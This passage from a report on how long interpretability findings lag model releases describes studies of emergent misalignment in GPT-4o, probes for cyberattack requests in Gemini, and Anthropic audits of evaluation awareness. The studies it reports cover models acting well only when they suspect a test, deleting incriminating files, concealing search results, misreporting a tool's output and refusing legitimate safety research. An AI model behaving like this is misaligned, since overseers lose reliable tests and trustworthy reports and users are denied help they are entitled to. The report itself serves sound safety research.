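Here *x* is the activation, *W<sub>enc</sub>* is the matrix that turns activations into feature strengths, and *b<sub>pre</sub>* is a constant. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training only has to make the reconstruction accurate, because TopK already keeps the number of active features small.

The team also reduced the number of dead (never active) features. They started training with each feature's input and output directions aligned, and they trained dead features to reconstruct what the active ones had missed. In OpenAI's largest autoencoder, 7 per cent of features were dead, compared with 65 per cent in Anthropic's largest. That works out to about 15 million working features for OpenAI and about 12 million for Anthropic, although Anthropic's autoencoder was twice the size.

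To see how much of GPT-4 the features captured, the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. OpenAI lists this as a limitation and estimates that fully mapping a leading model's concepts might require billions or trillions of features.

The same autoencoder scores 98.2 per cent on another common measure, which compares how much the reconstruction worsens the model's predictions with how much setting the activations to zero does. Gao and colleagues consider that measure misleading, because zeroing the activations worsens predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The tenfold figure is a better guide to how much the reconstruction missed.

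More computing power would have helped somewhat, because the researchers lacked enough to train the largest autoencoder until it stopped improving. They also compared models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's design and found that autoencoders for larger models needed more features to reach the same accuracy. A developer therefore has to build a larger autoencoder to describe its next, larger model equally well.

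Some of the features the team found in GPT-4 were quite abstract. One responded to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Others responded to the same concept in several languages, or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. Many features were much less clear, and a large fraction of the random examples of feature activity the researchers looked at did not fit any single concept, especially in GPT-4. They also trained on passages of only 64 tokens, which they admit may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

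The paper provides less evidence about GPT-4 than its title and length suggest, because the team ran many of its tests on GPT-2 small, a much smaller model from 2019. For example, when the researchers suppressed a profanity feature in the smaller model, it swore less.

OpenAI released its code and its GPT-2 autoencoders. For GPT-4, it released only a viewer that shows the text on which each feature is active. Outside researchers could browse the features but could not turn one up or down in GPT-4 to see the effect.

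### GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and published the study by Wang and colleagues 401 days later, on 18 June 2025.

OpenAI first published the study on its website, in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), which links to the full paper. Wang and colleagues submitted the paper to arXiv on 24 June, which would make the lag 407 days, and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. A reader who knew only the conference version would think the findings were at least six months newer than they are.

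The lag of 401 days is counted from the first public release of GPT-4o. OpenAI updated the model more than once under the same name and does not say which version it studied, so the experiments may have used a newer one. The lag would be 210 days if counted from the version of 20 November 2024 (arithmetic).

The research began with a finding by another team, Betley and colleagues, that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a small, specialised set of examples) to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. It is worrying because a company could accidentally make a model broadly harmful by training it on data with only a narrow fault.

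Wang and colleagues first tested how general the effect was. They used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and asked the copies 44 questions designed to bring out bad behaviour. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of the worst ones themselves.

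Training on wrong answers in any of the eight areas made the model misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. In OpenAI's example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The original GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables.

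To find out why, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's base model, the version that exists before a developer trains it to act as an assistant. They reasoned that the concepts that matter for this kind of generalisation probably form at that early stage. They then used the autoencoder to compare the ordinary GPT-4o with its misaligned copies. For each feature *i*, the comparison amounts to

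$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i(M_D) - \bar{f}_i(M)$$

where *f̄<sub>i</sub>* is the feature's average activity on the test questions, *M* the original model and *M<sub>D</sub>* the copy trained on data set *D*. A large positive value means that the bad training made the feature more active.

To test whether any of these features caused the bad behaviour, the researchers took the 1,000 that had risen most and added each in turn to the original model's activations. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. Subtracting these features from the misaligned copies made the copies behave better, which is strong evidence that the features contribute to the behaviour.

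The feature that had the strongest effect of the ten is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as Nazi war criminals and fictional villains. Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona feature. They propose that GPT-4o learned to represent many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens its representations of malicious ones. This would explain why a narrow fault in the data has such broad effects.

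Subtracting the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the copy trained on insecure code but worked less well in the one trained on bad legal advice. When the researchers added enough of the feature to make the original model misaligned, some of its answers were incoherent or broke off abruptly. According to OpenAI, further training can change a model in subtler ways than this kind of steering.

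The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Further training on 120 examples of secure code returned a copy trained on insecure code to 0 per cent misalignment. The activity of the toxic persona feature distinguished aligned models from misaligned ones, and it sometimes rose before the test questions revealed any misalignment. OpenAI suggests using such features as an early warning while it trains new models. If that works, the public benefit depends less on how old GPT-4o was at publication than on whether OpenAI can find equivalent features in the models it is training now.

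Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment in o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, by rewarding wrong answers during reinforcement learning. They found references to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. This part of the paper examines only the model's text, not its internals, so it can't be used to calculate a lag for o3-mini.

### A second study of GPT-4o

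In a December 2025 post, OpenAI used the same autoencoder to look at the features that bad training makes less active. The post gives only the month, so the lag is between 567 and 597 days. An early version of the experiments had already appeared in an updated appendix to the paper by Wang and colleagues, so some of the findings became public sooner.

The researcher took the 1,000 features that had weakened most and strengthened each one in the misaligned models. Several of the features realigned the models, and many of those concerned answering questions or giving advice. Strengthening the feature that had weakened most worked best, cutting both misalignment and incoherence to below 1 per cent in every misaligned model.

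This feature, which OpenAI calls the assistant persona feature, is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Weakening the helpful features in the original GPT-4o often did little to make it misaligned, whereas strengthening the toxic persona feature could cause misalignment and weakening it could reduce misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the toxic features drive misalignment and the helpful ones protect against it.

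The 2025 paper suggested that bad training strengthens a malicious character. The follow-up shows that it also weakens the model's usual character, and that restoring that character can be enough to fix the problem. Readers of the earlier paper therefore waited up to six months to learn an important part of the mechanism, even though OpenAI already had the model, the autoencoder and the misaligned copies.

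### OpenAI research without a usable release date

Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the lag for some of its other research on internals. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, do not name the model they studied. They mention that they typically use an autoencoder with 2 million features, about the size of the one for GPT-4o. This similarity is weak evidence that they studied GPT-4o. If they did, the lag was 567 days, counting to the post's date of 1 December 2025.

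Their method addresses a weakness in the earlier work. Comparing a model before and after bad training requires two closely related models, and the features that change most are not necessarily the ones that cause the behaviour. Testing all 2 million features one at a time would cost too much. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead estimate each feature's effect on an answer from a single model:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\left((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\right)$$

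In this formula, *a<sub>t</sub>* is the activation at token *t*, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *d<sub>i</sub>* is the direction of feature *i*. The gradient *g<sub>t</sub>* measures how a small change in the activation would affect the model's error on the answer, which is lower when the answer is more likely. The first bracket measures how sensitive the answer is to the feature, and the second measures how far the feature is above or below its usual level. A feature gets a high score if it is unusually active and strengthening it would make the answer more likely. The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, so it can be wrong for large changes.

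The researchers calculated this score for good and bad answers to the same prompts and looked for the features with the largest difference. They tried this method on a model that gave inaccurate health information and on one that endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature had the largest difference in both cases. It activates on angry political writing, and strengthening it in well-behaved models increased misaligned answers by 53 per cent and unwarranted agreement by 40 per cent.

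Surprisingly, one feature drives both malice and excessive agreement, and this finding might well be useful to people who study other models. But without the model's name, they cannot tell how old the evidence is or which OpenAI customers it concerned.

A second line of work uses models trained for research rather than production models. For *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, OpenAI trained small language models similar in design to GPT-2, but with only a few dozen connections per neuron instead of thousands. It wanted the models to be easier to understand from the start.

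A brief search of the web and arXiv found no OpenAI study of the internals of GPT-5 or any later production model, not counting anything in its system cards. The search was too small to rule one out, and the model that Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't name could be one of these newer models.

### Gemini

Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash as a preview in April 2025 and made it generally available that June. Kramár and colleagues published a study of the model in January 2026, about nine months after the preview and about seven months after general release.

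The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to estimate whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. The probes add very little to the cost of running the service, because Gemini has to compute the activations anyway to answer the prompt. Having a second language model read every prompt instead could double that cost.

Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Averaging a probe's score over a long prompt can dilute the signal from a short harmful passage, so one of the new designs takes the highest score instead:

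$$f(S) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\left(v_h^{\top} y_j\right)$$

Here *y<sub>j</sub>* is the processed activation at token *j*, and each *v<sub>h</sub>* is a direction the probe learns. The probe finds the token that best matches each direction and adds up the results.

The best probes classified prompts about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when the full model classified the roughly 8 per cent of prompts for which the probe's result was unclear, although the margin of uncertainty was wide. The methods did little against attackers who kept adapting their prompts to get past the probe.

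The paper explains less about its model than the GPT-4o studies do, because a probe can show that information about harmful intent is present in the activations without showing how the model uses it. Even so, Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the use of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, so Google was using the research before publishing it.

### Open-weight models

Google's Gemma models and many of Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, so a long lag by the developer matters less to outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly publish findings about their closed models, such as the existence of a toxic persona feature, while developers of open-weight models often publish sets of trained autoencoders that other researchers can use to look for findings of their own. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026)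 describes one such set, made at Alibaba, and lists several earlier ones. Google's Gemma Scope provides autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 is a similar set for Gemma 3. Qwen-Scope covers Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

| Tools | Models covered | Models released | Tools or paper published | Approximate lag in months (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (Google) | Gemma 2 | June 2024 | July 2024 | 1 |
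| Gemma Scope 2 (Google) | Gemma 3 | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 |
| Qwen-Scope (Alibaba) | Qwen3 | April 2025 | 2026, by June | 8 to 14 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (Alibaba), by He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B | April 2025 | June 2026 | 14 |

These figures are accurate only to about a month, and four cases are too few to establish a trend. Still, a developer can publish quickly when it chooses to. Google published Gemma Scope about a month after Gemma 2, which is shorter than any of the lags for closed models.

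A paper's date can also understate how long other researchers wait for tools. In June 2026, He and colleagues published their paper and promised to release the code and autoencoders "in the coming months". Other researchers could not yet use the tools, so the lag for them was longer than 14 months.

The Alibaba team trained its autoencoders on Qwen3 models with about 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It covered every layer of the two smaller models, with separate autoencoders for the residual stream and for the outputs of each layer's two main components. It covered only the first nine layers of the largest model. The dictionaries (sets of available features) for the smallest model were much smaller than OpenAI's, with about 16,000 or 65,000 features each.

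He and colleagues did not fix the number of active features, as OpenAI had done for GPT-4. They gave each feature its own threshold, below which its activity counts as zero:

$$\sigma(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *z<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of feature *i* before the cut, and *θ<sub>i</sub>* is its threshold. A complicated token can then have more active features than a simple one. Gao and colleagues had said that the lack of this flexibility was probably a weakness of their own method.

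The team replaced the activations at each layer of the smallest model with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. The reconstructions recovered most of the original performance at the first two layers, much less at the next few, and gradually more at later layers. The authors suggest that the layers with poor results are a transitional stage in which the model mixes features more heavily, but they did not test this.

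They also looked for features that make Qwen3 refuse a request. They recorded which features were active while the model produced a refusal, then strengthened those features on other requests, including harmless ones, and the model refused more often. The test counts any reply that contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, so it may count some replies that apologise and then help. The result mainly shows that the tools work, and anyone with the model's weights could have run a similar experiment in April 2025.

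Researchers outside Meta built one such set of tools in 2024, Llama Scope, which consists of autoencoders for Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. Neither table covers studies that Meta, xAI, Mistral or DeepSeek may have done on their own models, so the lack of entries is not evidence that these developers have published none.

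## Do findings about a model's internals now appear on release day?

Some findings about a model's internals now appear on release day, at least at Anthropic. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* came out with the model on 29 September 2025 and includes a long section on the model's internals. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, this was the first investigation of its kind on a leading language model. Its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview also contain research on internals, but its card for Claude Haiku 4.5 does not.

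The researchers could publish on release day because they had the model before customers did. They worked on snapshots, copies of the model from different points in its training. Some findings in the cards come from early snapshots that customers never used, so even when the lag is zero, the version studied can differ from the one on sale.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Most of the audit concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a situation is a test. Sonnet 4.5's answers often included remarks that it was being tested, and these became more common during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports a rate of about 13 per cent, much higher than for earlier models.

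Models that say they suspect they are being tested rarely go on to do anything harmful, so tests may make a model look safer than it would be in real use. Researchers could discard the tests in which a model says this, but that only works if the model always says so when it suspects a test. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked for signs of unspoken suspicion in the model's activations.

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After checking that the autoencoder worked about equally well on other snapshots, Anthropic compared an early snapshot with the final model and listed the features that had strengthened most. OpenAI had used much the same method to compare GPT-4o with its misaligned copies, but Anthropic compared two stages of one model's ordinary training.

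The researchers made the comparison on honeypots, which are invented scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave. Several of the ten features that had strengthened most were for fake or fictional material. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" ranked first on two of the four sets of scenarios. On one of those two sets, the researchers measured activity only while the model was reading the prompt, so the model's own remarks about tests can't have caused the increase. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

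Two features weakened, which suggests a real improvement in behaviour. One represents mystical, often harmful AI characters, and the other responds to attempts to make a model play a misaligned AI.

According to Transformer, Sonnet 4.5 appeared to learn to recognise when it was being tested. Anthropic instead thinks the ability may have existed near the start of post-training and that training made it more prominent. Findings from the UK AI Security Institute support this view. When asked to identify tests, Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at it compared with earlier models.

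The researchers also exaggerated the difference between two models' outputs, using the formula

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{target}} - z_{\text{previous}})$$

where each *z* is the set of scores a model gives to possible next tokens. With *α* at 0 the formula reproduces Sonnet 4.5, and with *α* at 1 it doubles whatever separates Sonnet 4.5 from the earlier model. The amplified model voiced suspicion more often and sooner, including in a scenario where the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 had not called the situation a test. This method uses only outputs, so it would not count as an internals study by itself, but it does suggest that the model can lean towards suspicion without voicing it.

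### What happened when researchers suppressed the suspicion

A feature can strengthen during training without affecting what the model does. To find out whether these features mattered, the researchers chose 14 vectors that seemed related to evaluation awareness and suppressed them one at a time. Ten were autoencoder features. The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one describing an AI in a simulated test and one describing an AI in an ordinary conversation. For these, the procedure amounts to

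$$v = h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{ordinary}}, \qquad h'_t = h_t - s\,v$$

Here *h<sub>test</sub>* and *h<sub>ordinary</sub>* are the activations at the end of the two prompts, *h<sub>t</sub>* is the activation at token *t* in a new scenario, and *s* sets the strength of the change. Subtracting *v* pushes the model towards treating the scenario as real.

| Scenarios | Unaltered model voices suspicion | Unaltered model acts harmfully | Harmful actions with a vector suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison |
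|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
| 50 on sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model voice suspicion less often on the honeypots. For most vectors, the model then took harmful actions in 5 per cent of cases or fewer, and for some it took none. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength and saw no harmful actions. By our calculation, that is none in about 1,000 trials, compared with eight or nine in 100 for the most effective vector, so disturbing the model is unlikely to explain the effect by itself. The evidence from the sabotage scenarios is much weaker, because "a few per cent" of 50 is only one or a few cases.

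In one honeypot, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant at a company that has been sharing confidential techniques with students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused to delete them and did not mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed one of the testing vectors, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that an unspoken suspicion of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But Anthropic notes that the change may instead have made the model reason less well, since it deleted the files without discussing whether it should.

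The researchers repeated the experiment in longer conversations run by an automated auditor, a second model that invents a situation and plays the other parts. In one conversation, Sonnet 4.5 managed a mine that was contaminating villages' drinking water. The unaltered model said the situation appeared to be a test and declined to continue. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept maximising production and treated the harm to the villages as an acceptable trade-off. Across 50 scenarios, suppressing this feature increased several kinds of bad behaviour. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and showed little sign of pursuing aims of its own.

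Suppressing these features doesn't show how much they matter when nobody interferes with the model. Anthropic's researchers therefore collected 1,000 unaltered responses to the honeypots and found that the features' activity only weakly predicted which ones would be harmful. They used the early snapshot because the final model voiced suspicion so often that too few other responses remained to analyse. Anthropic published this finding on release day, but it concerns a version the company never released.

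The early snapshot was also more sensitive to suppression. On the honeypots, some vectors raised its rate of harmful actions above Claude Sonnet 4's, which never happened with the final model. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests is due partly to evaluation awareness and partly to real improvement.

Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its testers, though it calls these experiments "far from airtight". Recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles. Alternatively, some vectors may combine evaluation awareness with good behaviour, so that suppressing them weakens both. Anthropic thinks this second explanation is less likely, because the paired prompts don't mention right or wrong, but it can't rule it out. It says it does not understand the mechanism.

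### Later system cards

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October 2025, 16 days after Sonnet 4.5. In its *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic says it did not investigate the model's internals because it wanted to focus its interpretability resources on models at the frontier of capability. Yet Haiku 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested even more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, with clear signs of suspicion in 9 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural audit. Without findings on Haiku 4.5's internals, Anthropic reasonably judged it very unlikely that this suspicion was hiding urgent problems, partly because its audit of the similar Sonnet 4.5 had been encouraging.

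Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, also discusses evaluation awareness. Anthropic had tried to reduce it by removing honeypot-like scenarios from the model's training. By the end of training, the model still voiced suspicion that it was being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, so its outputs alone would have suggested that the change had little effect.

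To study Opus 4.5's internals, researchers trained an autoencoder with about 3 million features and again suppressed vectors related to evaluation awareness. The model's responses expressed less suspicion of being tested, but harmful behaviour rose only slightly, and only in a few settings. In the automated audits, suppressing random features also increased bad behaviour, though by less, so some of the effect probably came simply from disturbing the model. Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness influenced Opus 4.5 noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5, but cautioned that the two sets of experiments used somewhat different vectors and tests.

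The researchers also used features to investigate a case of apparent dishonesty. An auditor gave an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 fake search results reporting that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model told the user that interpretability research was making interesting progress and did not mention the reports. Features for prompt injection, which is text planted to override a model's instructions, were active on the search results. A feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active.

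Anthropic's explanation is that training against prompt injection had taught the model to ignore suspicious text without comment, and that the model represented its silence as concealment. Researchers found the same pattern in some training transcripts. They also found that a feature for fraud activated when users asked the model to play a human character, even for harmless tasks such as customer service practice. In both cases the features provide information that isn't in the text, but they don't establish that the model intended to deceive anyone.

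Another check was for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. If Opus 4.5 had been hiding its knowledge of biology, suppressing evaluation awareness or refusal might have raised its scores on a set of biology questions. Suppressing either one had no significant effect.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and after

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, researchers applied more methods to a wider range of questions. They used an attribution graph to explain why the model sometimes misreported a software tool's output. In one case, the tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, but the model claimed the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, which raised the possibility that the model was lying.

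The graph pointed to a more innocent cause. Opus 4.6 had already computed the answer while reading the question, and that earlier result outweighed the tool's output when the model wrote its reply. But after writing "491", the model represented its statement as false and even deceptive. The graph therefore separates the cause of the error from how the model represented it afterwards. A list of features alone would have made the two harder to tell apart. The graph covers a single episode, and the card shows it only in outline.

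The researchers also applied an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, to the early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes switched languages. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the model represented that language long before switching to it.

A third investigation looked at why Claude refused to help with legitimate AI safety research. Opus 4.6 refused about 14 per cent of such requests in Anthropic's test, compared with around 60 per cent for the Claude 4.5 models. In one case, a user wanted to make test prompts more realistic so that models would not recognise them as tests, and Opus 4.6 refused, claiming that this would undermine safety evaluations. The explanation made little sense, so the researchers suspected that the model was hiding its real reason. But features for harmful and deceptive requests were active before the model began its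 reply, and no new features for concealment became active when it gave the explanation. The model seems to have refused because it misjudged the request.

The Opus 4.6 card also has sections on suppressing evaluation awareness, how features changed during training, and emotion-related features when the model was struggling with a problem.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview also has a section on white-box analysis, the company's term for research on internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, describes an autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The summary's examples include features for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion and guilt over wrongdoing. The card for Claude Opus 4.7 has a similar section. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests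 from real use, and that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

| Model | Released | Main questions about internals | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Evaluation awareness | 26 pages |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 October 2025 | None | 0 pages |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Evaluation awareness, concealment, role-play, sandbagging | 14 pages |
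| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Misreported tool results, language switching, refusals, evaluation awareness | 26 pages |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | Manipulation, concealment, evaluation awareness | up to 30 pages |

The count for Sonnet 4.5 comes from *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, a commentary which says this part is the card's longest section. The other counts are calculated from page numbers and include some pages that mix research on internals with other evidence. The end of the page range for Mythos Preview comes from *Section 4b*, another outside summary.

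The table does not cover Anthropic's cards for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Opus 5, or Opus 5.5; OpenAI's documents on GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra; or Google's reports on Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. These documents may contain research on internals, but without them, the evidence for findings on release day comes from one developer.

### What later papers added

Sonnet 4.5 allows the best comparison, because Anthropic published findings about its internals on release day and again 185 and 280 days later.

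The card deals with one suspected problem, that suspicion of a test could restrain Sonnet 4.5's bad behaviour. The paper on emotions by Sofroniew and colleagues, published 185 days after the model's release, identifies a different influence, which the card does not report. It found that a representation of an emotion could also change what the model did.

The paper also tests its vectors more systematically than the card does. For the card, Anthropic's researchers adjusted the strength of suppression by trial and error, looking for the largest visible effect that did not garble the output. Some vectors changed behaviour and others didn't, and the researchers could only suggest why. For the paper, Sofroniew and colleagues first checked their vectors on large collections of text they had not used to make them. They also looked at which words each vector promotes, such as "urgent" and "bankrupt"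 for the "desperate" vector. They used the same strength for all the vectors when testing their effect on the model's preferences.

The workspace paper, published 280 days after the model's release, is relevant to the hardest problem in the card, detecting thoughts that the model does not express. For the card, the researchers inferred unspoken suspicion from changes in behaviour and weak statistical predictions. The Jacobian lens, which reads unspoken words from the activations, would have helped with the audit, although evaluation awareness is not the paper's main subject.

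Neither paper's main aim was to explain how recognising a test changes Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, the question the card left open. The later work mostly broadened public knowledge of the model and did relatively little to finish the audit.

Opus 4.6 is a closer match, because its card and the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, published 91 days later, both cover language switching. The card described the fault inside the model, and the paper identified the likely cause in the training data, which a developer needs to know to fix the fault.

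### Do system cards count as studies?

One view is that the lag has disappeared for audit questions, such as whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. The work in the cards meets the definition of an internals study, and some readers already treat it as research. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly digest of papers, included the Sonnet 4.5 card in its September 2025 highlights.

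The timing also supports this view. Anthropic changed the training of Opus 4.5 in response to what it had found in Sonnet 4.5, and released the new model 56 days after the old one and 129 days before the emotion paper appeared. If we ignored cards, we would date the first study of Sonnet 4.5's internals to April 2026, months after Anthropic had published and used an earlier one.

The opposing view is that system cards are too narrow and too thinly documented to count as research on a model's internals. Developers also write them to a deadline. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on LessWrong, complains that Anthropic now releases models every month or two and gives outside testers only days. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, had an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 for eight days, starting 11 days before release. The commentary also objects that most of the testing is Claude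 evaluating Claude. These complaints concern the cards as a whole, but a deadline could also explain why the settings in the Sonnet 4.5 audit were chosen by trial and error.

The objection about thin documentation is weak for Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic gives the wording of the paired prompts, the number of trials, the results with random features and several rival explanations. It omits some details, including the exact strength of the suppression, but developers leave gaps in their papers too. Templeton and colleagues withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not name their model. The objection is stronger for short case studies, such as the single attribution graph for Opus 4.6.

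Cards are narrow, but so are some papers that clearly count as research on a model's internals. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, wrote a whole paper about how one model breaks lines. This is a reason to record which question each study answered, so that readers don't take a lag of zero on one question as the lag for everything the public might want to know about the model. For Sonnet 4.5, the lag is 0 days for evaluation awareness, 185 for emotion concepts and 280 for the workspace.

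Even audit findings appear on release day only if the developer chooses to do an audit. Anthropic did none for Haiku 4.5, and the earliest confirmed study of that model's internals came 204 days after its release.

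## How often had the model been superseded or withdrawn when the findings appeared?

In eight of eleven closed-model studies, the developer had released a newer model in the same tier by the time it published the findings. Withdrawal was much rarer. Anthropic and OpenAI did ten of the eleven studies, and neither company had deprecated the main model in any of those ten by publication.

The eleven papers are Anthropic's seven, OpenAI's one on GPT-4 and two on GPT-4o, and Google DeepMind's one on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The count excludes system cards, because a card comes out with its model and so describes the newest one in the tier. It also excludes OpenAI's study of an unnamed model, because nobody outside the company can tell which model came next.

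### Newer models in the same tier

| Study | Model | Next model in the tier | When it came out, relative to the study (arithmetic) | Successors by publication | Status at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 June 2024 | 30 days after | 0 | not deprecated |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5, 15 October 2025 | 202 days after | 0 | not deprecated |
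| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5, 15 October 2025 | 6 days before | 1 | not deprecated |
| Lindsey, on introspection | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 26 days after | 0 | not deprecated |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 February 2026 | 44 days before | 1 | not deprecated |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 21 days before | 1 | not deprecated |
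| the same | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5, 15 October 2025 | 204 days before | 1 | retired |
| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 February 2026 | 139 days before | 2 | not deprecated |
| the same | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | 81 days before | 2 | not deprecated |
| the same | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 151 days before | 3 | not deprecated |
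| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo (preview), November 2023 | about 7 months before | 2 | depends on the version |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 (preview), 27 February 2025 | 111 days before | 2 | not deprecated |
| OpenAI, on helpful assistant features | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 (preview), 27 February 2025 | 277 to 307 days before | 4 or 5 | not deprecated |
| Kramár and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash (preview), 17 December 2025 | 15 to 45 days before | 1 | not confirmed |

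The table leaves out Claude Haiku 4.5, which two of the papers cover, because it was still the newest Haiku when both appeared. It also leaves out the eight older models in the introspection paper.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists release dates for all of these successors. Its dates for the newer Claude models agree with Anthropic's own. Anthropic sets each current model's earliest possible retirement date exactly a year after its release, such as 17 February 2027 for Sonnet 4.6 and 16 April 2027 for Opus 4.7. The table differs from Epoch only on the GPT-4 Turbo preview, which Epoch dates to January 2024. The model's name, gpt-4-1106-preview, suggests 6 November 2023.

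Whether a study appeared before the next release depended on both the lag and how often the developer updated that tier. Anthropic took 345 days to replace Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the attribution-graph study, with a lag of 143 days, appeared well before the replacement. It replaced Opus 4.6 after only 70 days, so a lag of 91 days was too long. Anthropic then released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, 42 days after Opus 4.7, and Sonnet 5 on 30 June. When the workspace paper appeared six days later, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 were both two models behind.

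In three of the eleven studies, the model examined had no successor at publication, but two of those models were superseded within a month. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 30 days after the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, and Opus 4.5 came out 26 days after the introspection paper. A month after publication, therefore, a newer model in the same tier was available for ten of the eleven studies. The exception is the attribution-graph study of Claude 3.5 Haiku.

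OpenAI's figures require more judgement, because in these years the company did not sort its models into tiers as clearly as Anthropic did. The table counts every general-purpose GPT model without a label such as "mini", but excludes the o-series reasoning models, such as o3, which OpenAI sold alongside GPT-4o. The result for GPT-4 is clear under any rule, because OpenAI had released the general version of GPT-4 Turbo (9 April) and GPT-4o (13 May, 24 days before the paper) by 6 June 2024.

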